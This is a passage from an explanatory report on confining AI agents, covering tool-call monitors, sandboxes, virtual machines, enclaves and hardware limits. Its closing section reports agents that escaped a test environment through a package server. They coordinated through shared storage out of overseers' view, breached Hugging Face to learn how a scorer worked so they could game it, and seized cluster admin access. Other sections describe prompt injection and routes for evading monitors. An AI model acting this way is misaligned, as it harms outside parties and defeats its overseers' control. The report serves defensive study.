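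Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions can also require steps to happen in a particular order. In one test, Palumbo and colleagues prevented a coding agent from publishing its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit. In another, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a drug database. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials when given only instructions, and none when FORGE enforced the rule. Their answers were correct in every trial under both arrangements.

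Under the threat model, the agent and everything it reads may be hostile. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records the history accurately. Code could bypass FORGE by opening a network connection without using the libraries FORGE has wrapped, so a deployer also needs restrictions in the operating system.

Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare several policies on GPT-4o. In each configuration below, the harness also repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence. FIDES, an earlier design, labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and blocks all consequential calls once untrusted text is in the agent's context. The provenance policy instead checks whether the user asked for the specific action and where the action's target came from.

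| Added protection | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model for each request | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |

The two FORGE policies provide similar protection, but the FIDES policy reduces completed work by about 50 points and the provenance policy by about 21. The same software enforces both, so the difference comes from how finely each policy separates harmful calls from useful ones. The list of permitted tools reduces completed work by only about 10 points and stops most of the attacks, which may be enough where a successful attack would do little damage. These figures come from one type of attack on a model that is no longer among the strongest,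 so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

Enforcement can also help agents complete more tasks. When FORGE enforced an airline's rules on a customer service benchmark, the average success rate across three newer models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. In a retail version, it rose from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent. An agent that tried to cancel an ineligible booking, for example, received an explanation and could correct itself. The benchmark is a favourable test for a monitor because it provides hundreds of lines of written rules in advance and counts compliance as part of the task.

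### Labels that stay with files

A coding agent can run arbitrary programs, so the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. Sistla and colleagues designed Tether for this setting. In their example, an agent may read a company's inventory and upload status reports to an outside site, but may not upload the inventory. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory over the report, and then runs the upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and block the second, even though the commands are identical.

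Tether runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds back any outgoing network requests. It uses these observations to work out what the command did, such as copying one file to another. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the requests; otherwise it discards both.

The policy depends on labels, which in the simplest version run from public through internal and sensitive to secret. Copying a file copies its label, so the report becomes sensitive once it contains the inventory. The agent's own context has a label too. If *T* is that label and *L*(*f*) is the label of file *f*, then:

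after the agent reads *f*, *T* becomes max(*T*, *L*(*f*))

the agent may upload *f* only if max(*T*, *L*(*f*)) = public, or the destination is on an approved list

The labels persist, so it makes no difference how many intermediate files the agent uses.

Tether's threat model is an attacker who can control every command the agent issues and know the whole policy, but cannot alter the monitor. When Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 per cent). The classifier in Anthropic's coding agent caught 91.6 per cent of the attacks and stopped 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave the classifier the same policy in writing, it stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5 per cent) but caught fewer attacks (89.2 per cent).

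The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes those with background processes or database queries. The researchers also refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so it might do worse on unfamiliar work. Because they replayed recordings, they could not see whether a live agent would have found another way to finish the task after a block.

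Most of the false alarms came from the agent editing protected files when the task had not called for it, which a company might want to know about anyway. Another 17 came from how Tether infers what a command does. A search through a folder opens every file in it, so Tether treats the agent as having read the secret ones and restricts the agent from then on.

### A cap on refunds

The shop's refund agent shows why a monitor may need to remember earlier calls even when no secrets are involved. Suppose the only rule is that a refund can't exceed $50. Each call complies, but 400 refunds cost the shop 400 × $50 = $20,000. To limit the total, the monitor has to keep a running sum. Let *T* be the amount refunded so far today and *r* the next refund:

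allow if *r* ≤ $50 and *T* + *r* ≤ $500, then set *T* to *T* + *r*

Ten refunds of $50 bring *T* to $500, and the monitor denies the eleventh, so the shop can lose at most $500 in a day.

The monitor can still misapply a short rule like this. If two requests arrive together when *T* is $450, each passes the check separately and the total reaches $550, unless the monitor checks and updates *T* in a single step. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in FORGE, which may base a decision on an incomplete history when one function starts several tasks at once.

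Whoever sets a limit on total refunds also has to decide whose refunds count towards it. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an operator splitting $1,000 of refunds across ten sessions, each within a $100 cap. The proposed contract prices the operator's insurance using the combined refunds from all the sessions, and a limit that blocks refunds would need to combine them too.

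The daily cap limits how fast money leaves but not the total, so a fault that nobody notices for 40 days still costs $20,000. The cap also counts valid and fraudulent refunds alike, so ten fraudulent refunds in the morning would use up the cap and leave honest customers waiting until the next day.

Some monitors can't easily express the rule. In FORGE, the policy's author has to handle the timestamps by hand. Sistla and colleagues list counts and rate limits as future work for Tether, and say that Dogwood, an Amazon Web Services policy engine that evaluates rules over the history of tool calls, already tracks them.

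### Harm made of permitted calls

An agent can do harm even if every call it makes is allowed. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports refund tests in which a customer asked for $1,200, which was over the limit, and the agent was supposed to refer the request to a person. Nine transactions stayed within the cap on each call but broke the required procedure. The test also counted a partial refund as a failure if the customer had not agreed to it.

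The problem is worse for the coding agent, because its permission to edit the repository also covers malicious edits. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 per cent of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22 per cent in the other can be judged only by a person or model that understands the content. A policy could block malicious edits by forbidding all edits, but then the agent would be useless. The FIDES policy's result on AgentDojo is a milder case of the same trade-off.

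One response is to write rules about the subject matter. Arunkumar and colleagues consider agents that schedule maintenance for jet engines. A call that reports three remaining cycles of use for a healthy engine breaks no rule about permissions or data sources, but it could lead to an expensive and needless replacement. Their monitor relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never rises, and that it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. On test data, this check cut what they call a covert attacker's reach on healthy engines from 0.529 to 0.046, while sending 2.7 per cent of clean readings to a person. It did not stop attacks that changed parts of the work order other than the repair's urgency. Most office work also lacks physical constraints like these on which to base a check.

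Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a classifier that labels content and sends the result to the monitor. This covers more cases, but the guarantee then depends on the classifier's accuracy.

A third reply is that a monitor limits the damage even when it can't recognise the harm, as the daily refund cap does. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a model entirely under an attacker's control still succeeded in doing something unauthorised in 23 per cent of episodes under the strictest monitor. The average harm was 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 10, because the attacker was limited to acts such as writing a false report or putting a deceptive link in a permitted email. But the researchers assigned severity by tool, so every false report scored 3 whatever it contained, even though a false safety report could do far more harm than that score implies.

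### Who writes the policy

A monitor enforces whatever policy it receives, including any mistakes in it. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE will permit an unsafe action if the policy does. Writing a good policy is hard partly because an agent's task can change with each request.

How hard a policy is to write also depends on the level at which it applies. Browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would be nearly meaningless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that instead applies its rules to the messages between the browser and the website, where purchases and file deletions can be recognised.

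Developers can take a long time to write a policy. According to Sistla and colleagues, security specialists spent around five years developing practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for the Linux operating system. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to propose and revise their own benchmark policy, which has 24 rules and many exceptions. People also disagree about what a policy should allow. Michael and Roesner imagine a company rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate a customer who uses a specialist travel agency, and would be too lax for one who never wants an agent to share passport details.

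Few users know Datalog, the language the rules are written in, so FORGE can use a language model to translate plain English into rules. The translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, because the model may omit a condition or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement in the English text has a corresponding rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

Other systems have a model predict the policy from each request. This suits open-ended tasks, and the monitor can still enforce the policy strictly, but if the model predicts the wrong policy, the agent gets the wrong limits. If the model also sees untrusted text, an attacker may be able to influence the policy. FORGE avoids this by requiring a fixed policy before the agent starts, so the policy doesn't adapt to new tasks.

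### Asking a person

A monitor can also pass a decision to a person, and the protection this gives depends on exactly what that person approves. Dongol compares two versions of an email agent. In one, the user approves the next use of the sending tool, and an injected instruction can use that approval to send private data before the agent sends the real reply. In the other, the user approves the exact message, and the monitor blocks anything else.

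Approval works poorly as the only protection because small chances of failure add up, as they do with repeated attacks on a model. A reviewer who misses one harmful request in ten has about an 88 per cent chance of missing at least one of 20 independent harmful requests. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a compromised model that repeatedly submitted requests got a severe action approved in more than 90 per cent of episodes, even when the simulated reviewer never tired. They propose an approval budget, under which the monitor automatically denies further requests after a fixed number in one episode.

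Their simulations also suggest that people should review milder, permitted actions that follow contact with untrusted text, as well as the most severe actions. Sending reviewers only the most severe actions made no difference, because the strictest monitor had already blocked the harmful ones. When reviewers also saw the milder actions, average harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26. This partly addresses the problem of harmful permitted calls, but it required roughly one approval for every two ordinary tasks. No real reviewers took part, and real ones may start approving requests without reading them.

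Michael and Roesner survey 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Twelve enforce the policy deterministically, meaning the decision doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. This count includes systems in which the user makes the decision. Of the 21 systems, twelve require little effort from users, and eleven express policies in a formal language.

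Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three, but they list FORGE under all three headings. Whether FORGE is an exception depends on how much weight one gives to the unverified translation from English. Either way, strict enforcement is fairly common among the proposals, and getting a precise policy from someone who has little time to write one is harder.

The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 mostly avoided that problem by asking the user repeatedly or by having another model review the actions. ChatGPT's chat mode required the user to approve every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. Commercial agents did let users change their permissions later, which few of the academic designs allow.

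## How do sandboxes and hardware confine an agent?

A rule on tool calls applies only to what the agent asks the harness to do. If a coding agent writes a test script and asks to run it, the monitor receives an ordinary request to run tests. Once started, the script can open files, launch other programs and connect to other computers without making another tool call. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* argues for enforcing limits in the operating system because software that intercepts tool calls has no control over a separate process once it is running, and because attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one.

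The script still has to make a system call to open a file or a network connection. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can refuse the call, and it applies the same check whichever program makes it. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI uses this check for its coding agent. Every command starts inside the sandbox, and every process descended from it stays there. If the test script starts a Python program that starts a download tool, the download tool has no more access than the script.

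The kernel controls access to files and network connections, so it can block all writes to a folder but can't apply a rule such as "no refund above $50". A deployer who needs both kinds of rule can combine isolation with a tool-call monitor. Brooker describes a cloud design in which the agent runs in an isolated environment that sends network traffic only through a gateway that checks tool calls. The isolation ensures that every action affecting the outside world passes through the gateway, which a tool-call monitor can't ensure alone.

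### The Codex sandbox

Without a sandbox, Codex running on a user's own computer would have all the permissions of the person who started it. The sandbox removes some of them. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the defaults for a workspace that is a Git repository, meaning that the program Git records its change history.

Commands can read almost any file that the user can read. Compilers and build tools rely on libraries and settings stored outside the repository, so a stricter rule would break a lot of ordinary work. OpenAI acknowledges that commands may also be able to read files containing API keys elsewhere on the machine. NVIDIA's guidance recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but doesn't list this as a mandatory control.

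Commands can write in temporary folders as well as the workspace, but a few folders inside the workspace stay read-only. One of these, `.codex`, holds Codex's configuration, which can include the setting for network access. An agent that could edit it might loosen its own limits for the next session. Another, `.git`, contains hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at moments such as saving a change. NVIDIA warns that an agent's hooks often run outside the sandbox. It says that no agent should be able to edit its configuration files, even with the user's approval, and that users should make such changes by hand.

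By default, commands have no network access, so they can't upload what they read. This matters more because reading is so unrestricted that a command may find an API key. The block also stops commands from downloading packages, so users have a regular reason to turn the network on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, doing so gives commands unrestricted network access unless the user also enables a proxy, a program that passes traffic only to approved addresses. The proxy is off by default and doesn't fully prevent DNS rebinding, in which an approved web address starts to point to a machine on the user's private network. GitLab, whose own agent platform uses a similar list of approved addresses, adds that an agent that takes over an approved service can use that service's connections too.

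OpenAI gives an example of harm that these limits would not stop. The agent could insert malicious code into a formatting tool installed in the workspace. Git often ignores the folder that holds such tools, so the change might not appear in its list of edits. If the user's editor runs the tool on every save, the malicious code then runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training, rather than a technically enforced limit, to make this unlikely.

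Codex can also run a command that needs more access outside the sandbox if the user, or a second model acting in the user's place, approves it. If the second model fails or returns something unreadable, Codex refuses the request. For its own engineers, OpenAI lets common harmless commands, such as listing proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval. These exceptions save time, but they make the limit depend also on the reviewer's judgement and on whether the listed commands are as harmless as they look.

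The strength of the block varies with the operating system. macOS and Linux have built-in tools for restricting a process, but Wiesen found nothing suitable on Windows. His first Windows sandbox ran commands under a special identity that could write only where the sandbox allowed. To block network access, it changed the settings that most programs check before connecting, so their traffic went to an address where nothing answered. This stopped Git and package installers, but a program that ignored the settings could still connect. Wiesen calls this block "advisory". It was much like an instruction-only rule, but with instructions given to programs instead of a model. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Setting it up requires an administrator's permission, which Wiesen had hoped to avoid.

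An agent can also run without its sandbox. GitLab's sandbox needs certain software and privileges on the machine where the agent runs. If these are missing, the agent runs anyway, unprotected, with a warning in the job log. Engineers call this failing open. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the sandbox fail closed, which means the job stops instead. However, the setting checks for the sandbox program, and a project with a customised environment supplies its own copy, so GitLab can't guarantee isolation there.

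### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The Codex sandbox restricts processes that run among the user's ordinary files and programs. A container gives the agent its own files and programs but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on a hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several virtual machines.

| Design | Shared with the host | Trusted base against an escape |
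|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, installed programs and most files | The host kernel and the sandbox's rules |
| Container | Kernel, plus any folders the user shares | The host kernel and the container software |
| Virtual machine | Physical hardware, plus any folders the user shares | The hypervisor, the software that imitates devices, and the processor |

The difference matters when the kernel has a flaw. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in any part that a permitted system call can reach might let a program escape a process sandbox or a container. In a virtual machine, the program makes its system calls to the guest's kernel. If it took over that kernel, it would control the guest but would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the imitated devices, to reach the host.

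That second layer can be fairly small. In *Firecracker* (2020), Agache, Brooker and colleagues describe a program of about 50,000 lines of code that runs stripped-down virtual machines, known as microVMs. QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, has more than a million lines. The host's kernel must still be trusted, because Firecracker uses it to control the processor's virtualisation features, but the guest can reach only a narrow part of it.

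NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for this reason, and InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes a commercial service that runs coding agents in microVMs. OpenAI chose the weaker separation on users' own machines mainly for convenience, because developers customise their laptops heavily and reproducing that set-up in a container takes work. Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, which he describes as a much stronger box. He rejected it because Codex has to work on the user's actual files and tools, and because Windows Home doesn't include it.

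In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) tries a setup in which the user starts Codex or another agent as usual, but every command the agent issues runs in a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can reach only the folders and network addresses the user has allowed. Willison built three prototypes, one of which uses a full virtual machine.

Stronger isolation doesn't protect whatever the user places inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the credentials for Codex. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes how to keep credentials out by adding them to a request at the network layer, after it has left the agent's environment. The altered formatting tool is harder to deal with. If a virtual machine shares the workspace with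 the host, the agent can still leave malicious code there for the user's editor to run, even if the hypervisor has no flaws.

### Kairos

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks what crosses the boundary of a virtual machine, including changes to shared files. An unmodified agent runs in a microVM with three ways out: a folder shared with the host, the network, and the user's terminal. The monitor runs on the host and handles the traffic on all three. It receives the same file operations and network requests whether the agent calls a tool or runs a script it wrote.

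Suppose the agent is setting up a repository by following a stranger's online guide, and one step is to install a Git hook. Many legitimate guides include this step, so a monitor that always blocked it would disrupt ordinary work. This hook steals a key, but the evidence appears only when it runs. Kairos therefore puts the hook in a copy of the folder that only the agent can use, and the agent carries on. When the agent next saves a change in Git, the hook runs inside the microVM and tries to send the key out. The monitor blocks the transfer, and Kairos discards the hook before it reaches the user's real folder.

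For each proposed effect *e*, the monitor chooses among three responses:

refuse, if a rule forbids *e*

release, if the values that steer *e* come from trusted sources and its data may go to that destination

defer, otherwise

The values that determine an action's effect include the recipient of a message or the command to run. A summary may contain a stranger's words, but a stranger should not be able to choose who receives it. When the monitor defers a decision, it can hold a file change, or give the agent a stand-in reply while a request waits. It can't do this when the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a web page, so it has to decide on those requests before the agent continues.

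A separate language model decides the deferred cases, though a person could instead. The model bases its decisions on the user's task and the record of the agent's past actions, and it can't release anything that a rule forbids. Because Kairos can hold an action and carry it out later, it can enforce some policies that Schneider's security automata cannot.

Hempel and colleagues claim that every effect that leaves the microVM passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside ever observes an effect the monitor refuses. These guarantees hold even if the agent is entirely hostile, provided that the microVM has no exit that bypasses the monitor and the host works correctly. The one deliberate exception is traffic to the provider whose servers run the agent's model. The monitor logs this traffic and lets it through, on the assumption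 that the provider isn't working with the attacker.

The guarantees don't cover whether the monitor releases the right effects. The researchers could only measure that, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Protection | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
| Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 |
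| CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| Kairos | 2.7 | 85.1 | 69.5 |

CaMeL scores much lower here than the 77 per cent that Aljumaily and colleagues cite, probably in part because Hempel and colleagues enforced its security policies and had no user to approve blocked actions. A strict version of Kairos that refused every doubtful effect let through about as many attacks as the normal version but completed only 42.7 per cent of the tasks that involved no attack. Deferral and the second model therefore let Kairos complete many more tasks with little apparent loss of security.

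On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent, because later steps often needed something the monitor was holding. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect kept 90 per cent of their success rate, and those with two or more kept 62 per cent. In a third test, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds and succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the second model mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

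These scores provide little evidence about the microVM because the benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so there was no boundary to monitor. The researchers used an adapter to turn each simulated call into an event for Kairos to evaluate. They tested the decision rules thoroughly, but at the real boundary they measured only the added delay, which was about two milliseconds for each file operation and about one for each network request. The monitor would also have less information at a real boundary, since it would receive file paths and network addresses instead of named tools with labelled arguments.

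Kairos recognises data by matching text, so it may miss a secret that the agent has encoded. A hostile agent could then send the secret to a destination that is trusted under the policy. The confinement guarantees would still hold, because the request would pass through the monitor, but the monitor would let the secret through.

### What hardware guarantees

Processors use privilege levels to enforce the boundary between a program and the kernel. Ordinary programs run at a low level, where the processor blocks instructions that control devices or change which memory a program can use. A system call transfers control to the kernel, which runs at a higher level. Virtualisation adds another level for the hypervisor. Without privilege levels, a program could bypass the kernel's checks and control the disk or network card directly.

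Other hardware mechanisms protect against different people or block different routes. None of them interprets what the agent is trying to achieve.

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege levels | The agent's programs can't alter the kernel or control devices directly | Whether a permitted system call serves the user's task |
| Protected enclave | The host's operating system can't read or change the software inside | Whether the software inside is safe |
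| Attestation | A genuine chip started a particular version of the software | What the agent has read since then, or what it intends |
| Key held in a chip | Nobody can copy the key | Whether a request to use the key is legitimate |
| One-way network link | No data can travel in the reverse direction | Whether the data going forward is harmful |
| Physical disconnection | No traffic passes over the missing connection | What people carry in and out |

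An enclave is an area of memory that the processor isolates and encrypts, so that even the computer's administrator can't read it through the operating system. Intel's SGX protects part of a program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. An enclave protects what is inside it from the host, which is the reverse of what a sandbox does. Putting an agent in an enclave would keep its data private from a cloud company but would not restrict the agent. To strengthen a limit, a deployer would instead put the monitor and its keys in the enclave, where someone who controls the host can't quietly alter them, although that person can still switch the machine off.

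Attestation lets a remote party check which software an enclave is running before trusting it. For example, a payment service could use attestation to accept refund requests only from an approved monitor.

1. As the monitor loads, the processor computes a hash of its code, a short number that changes if the code changes.
2. The payment service sends a random number *n*, which prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
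3. The processor signs both with a key *k* that only a genuine chip should hold, producing Sign(*k*, hash, *n*).
4. The payment service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved version.
5. If both match, the payment service gives the monitor a credential for making refunds.

The signature shows which code the processor loaded, but the payment service still has to decide whether that code enforces a sensible policy. Attesting the agent itself would reveal even less about its behaviour. An injected instruction changes a model's input but not its weights, so the model's hash stays the same.

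A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a separate chip that can sign similar statements about a whole computer. OpenAI and Cisco use one in Shirudo, their software for protecting Linux servers, to support a verifiable record of which protections operators load or remove. A TPM can also hold keys that never leave it. If the coding agent's company keeps its software-signing key in a TPM, an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key and use it after losing access. While the attacker still has access, though, they can get the chip to sign a malicious release unless something else checks the request.

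A one-way link, often called a data diode, can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An outgoing link can send an agent's logs to a separate machine, where the agent can't read or alter them. An incoming link lets an agent receive documents without sending anything back over it, but the documents may contain injected instructions, and the agent's results need another route out if anyone is to use them.

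Disconnecting the machine from all networks removes even that problem while it stays disconnected. However, most commercial agents would then stop working because their models run on the vendor's servers, so a company would need a model that runs on its own machines. It would also need to control what staff carry in on portable drives, which is how the Stuxnet malware is widely believed to have reached an isolated Iranian uranium plant.

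### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to a server's memory modules could defeat enclaves cheaply. In all three attacks below, they placed a small device between the processor and the memory.

| Work | Guarantee lost | Access and cost | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | Secrecy and integrity of SGX memory; reliability of SEV-SNP attestation | Brief access to a server with DDR4 memory; about $50 | Intel and AMD said such attacks were out of scope |
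| *WireTap* | Secrecy of SGX's attestation key | Access to a server with DDR4 memory; under $1,000 | Intel said the attack was out of scope |
| *TEE.fail* | Secrecy of attestation keys for Intel and AMD enclaves | Access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, plus control of its software; under $1,000 | Intel and AMD said the attack was out of scope, and AMD planned no fix |

*BadRAM*, an earlier paper by De Meulemeester, Oswald and others, showed that altered memory modules could undermine AMD's protection. AMD responded with a firmware update that checks the memory when the computer starts. The new device in *Battering RAM*, which the two wrote with colleagues, behaves normally during the check and interferes afterwards. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) exploit a different weakness. The encryption always turns the same data at the same memory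 address into the same scrambled text, so an observer can recognise values that repeat.

Losing an attestation key does more damage than losing the contents of one enclave, because whoever holds the key can sign a statement that approved software is running on protected hardware when it isn't. The payment service in the earlier example couldn't detect the false statement. Chuang and colleagues also showed that the stolen keys undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, so an operator could falsely claim to run AI models under the processors' protection.

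These physical attacks don't let an agent escape by itself, because they need a person at the server. Enclaves remain useful against an agent or outsider who can attack only through software. They are much weaker against the server's owner or maintenance staff, and customers have to trust those people because the manufacturers treat physical attacks as out of scope.

### Limits built into AI chips

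Limits built into AI chips are often meant to restrict the chip's owner. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to certain countries, and most proposals for built-in limits aim to enforce these controls after a chip has left the seller.

One proposal is to check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within a maximum distance:

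*d* ≤ *ct* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds comes from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network delays only make a chip appear further away, so they can make a nearby chip fail the check but can't help a distant one pass. A distant chip could pass if its owner extracted the signing key and gave it to a computer near the server, so the attacks on attestation keys matter here too.

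In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips, but it had not become law by the end of the year. In July, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks. Nvidia wrote in August that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have them. In December, Reuters reported that the company had built software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays. The software was optional, so customers who smuggle chips would presumably not install it.

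Usage licences would go further by letting a chip do only a limited amount of work before it needs a new signed licence. A regulator could stop renewing licences for a chip that had gone missing. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) examines this scheme and another that would allow each chip fast connections only with a fixed group of others, making it harder to assemble enough chips to train a very large model. Both were still proposals at the end of 2025. Licensing would need firmware that the owner can't replace and keys that the owner can't extract, and it would give whoever issues the licences power over every customer's computers.

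Location checks and licences limit who may run a system and where, while the Codex sandbox and Kairos limit what an agent may do once it is running. OpenAI's settings for its own engineers include both kinds of limit. One setting ties Codex to a particular ChatGPT workspace, and others control which commands it may run. A coding agent that leaks customer data from a licensed chip in an approved country would pass the location and licence checks. If the regulator then withdrew the licence, the agent would stop, along with every other program that depended on the chip.

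## How do limits fail when the agent cannot change them?

A limit can fail even if the agent cannot edit its policy or turn off its monitor. Often the component that enforces the limit works as intended, but its designers were wrong about something else in the system. The table lists six assumptions that can be false, with examples from the coding agent that may edit one repository and download packages from one server.

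| Assumption | How it could be false for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Every route passes a check | A script opens a connection that the tool-call monitor never receives |
| Permitted services reach no further than the agent | The package server can connect to any website, and the agent can make it do so |
| No trusted software outside the boundary acts on the agent's output | The developer's editor runs a formatting tool that the agent has altered |
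| The permission is no broader than the task | A key for reading one repository can also delete others |
| The settings match the design | The network block that everyone relies on is switched off |
| The person approving reads the request | The developer approves the fiftieth command without looking at it |

A monitor on tool calls can miss what a script does, which is one reason to add a sandbox. The other five assumptions can fail even when every route goes through a check.

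### The confused deputy

The package server may be a confused deputy, a program that can be led to use its authority on behalf of someone who has less. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its use, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in the system folder that held the statistics file, which also held the billing records. A customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer presumably had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

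Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. The compiler had been correct until Tymshare gave it the extra permission. Making the compiler reject writes to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and making it reject writes to the whole folder would have blocked customers with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare let the compiler specify whose authority it was using for each request, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

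Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there.

The coding agent's package server is in the same position as the compiler. It needs an internet connection to fetch packages it doesn't yet hold, while the agent can connect only to the server. If the agent can make the server fetch any address the agent chooses, the agent has internet access in practice. The firewall would not block this, because it allows the agent to contact the server and the server to contact the internet. The company could prevent this by stocking the server with approved packages in advance and then disconnecting it from the internet, but this would cause some delay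 whenever a developer needed a new package.

An agent can also be a confused deputy, a term Hempel and colleagues use for an agent that follows an injected instruction and so uses its owner's permissions for a stranger.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment through a package server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They worked in isolated containers without direct internet access, but they could download packages from Artifactory, an internet-connected server that OpenAI hosted inside its research network.

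The main false assumption was that the package server would only supply packages to the agents. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through flaws in the package server, which it was permitted to use.

OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately, but they all used the same server, many with the same credential. From May onwards, agents left notes for one another on that server, and at first they did not need to exploit a security flaw to do so. OpenAI had restricted each agent's connections without considering that agents could communicate through shared file storage.

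Two outside organisations studied the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

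Many of the agents that did take part had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. Agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

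The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live service, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which triggered an alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to discover what had happened. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, removed the package server from the environment and required a microVM sandbox for every workload there. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation, according to a commentary in SC Media.

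Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. They didn't examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### What the reduced safeguards change

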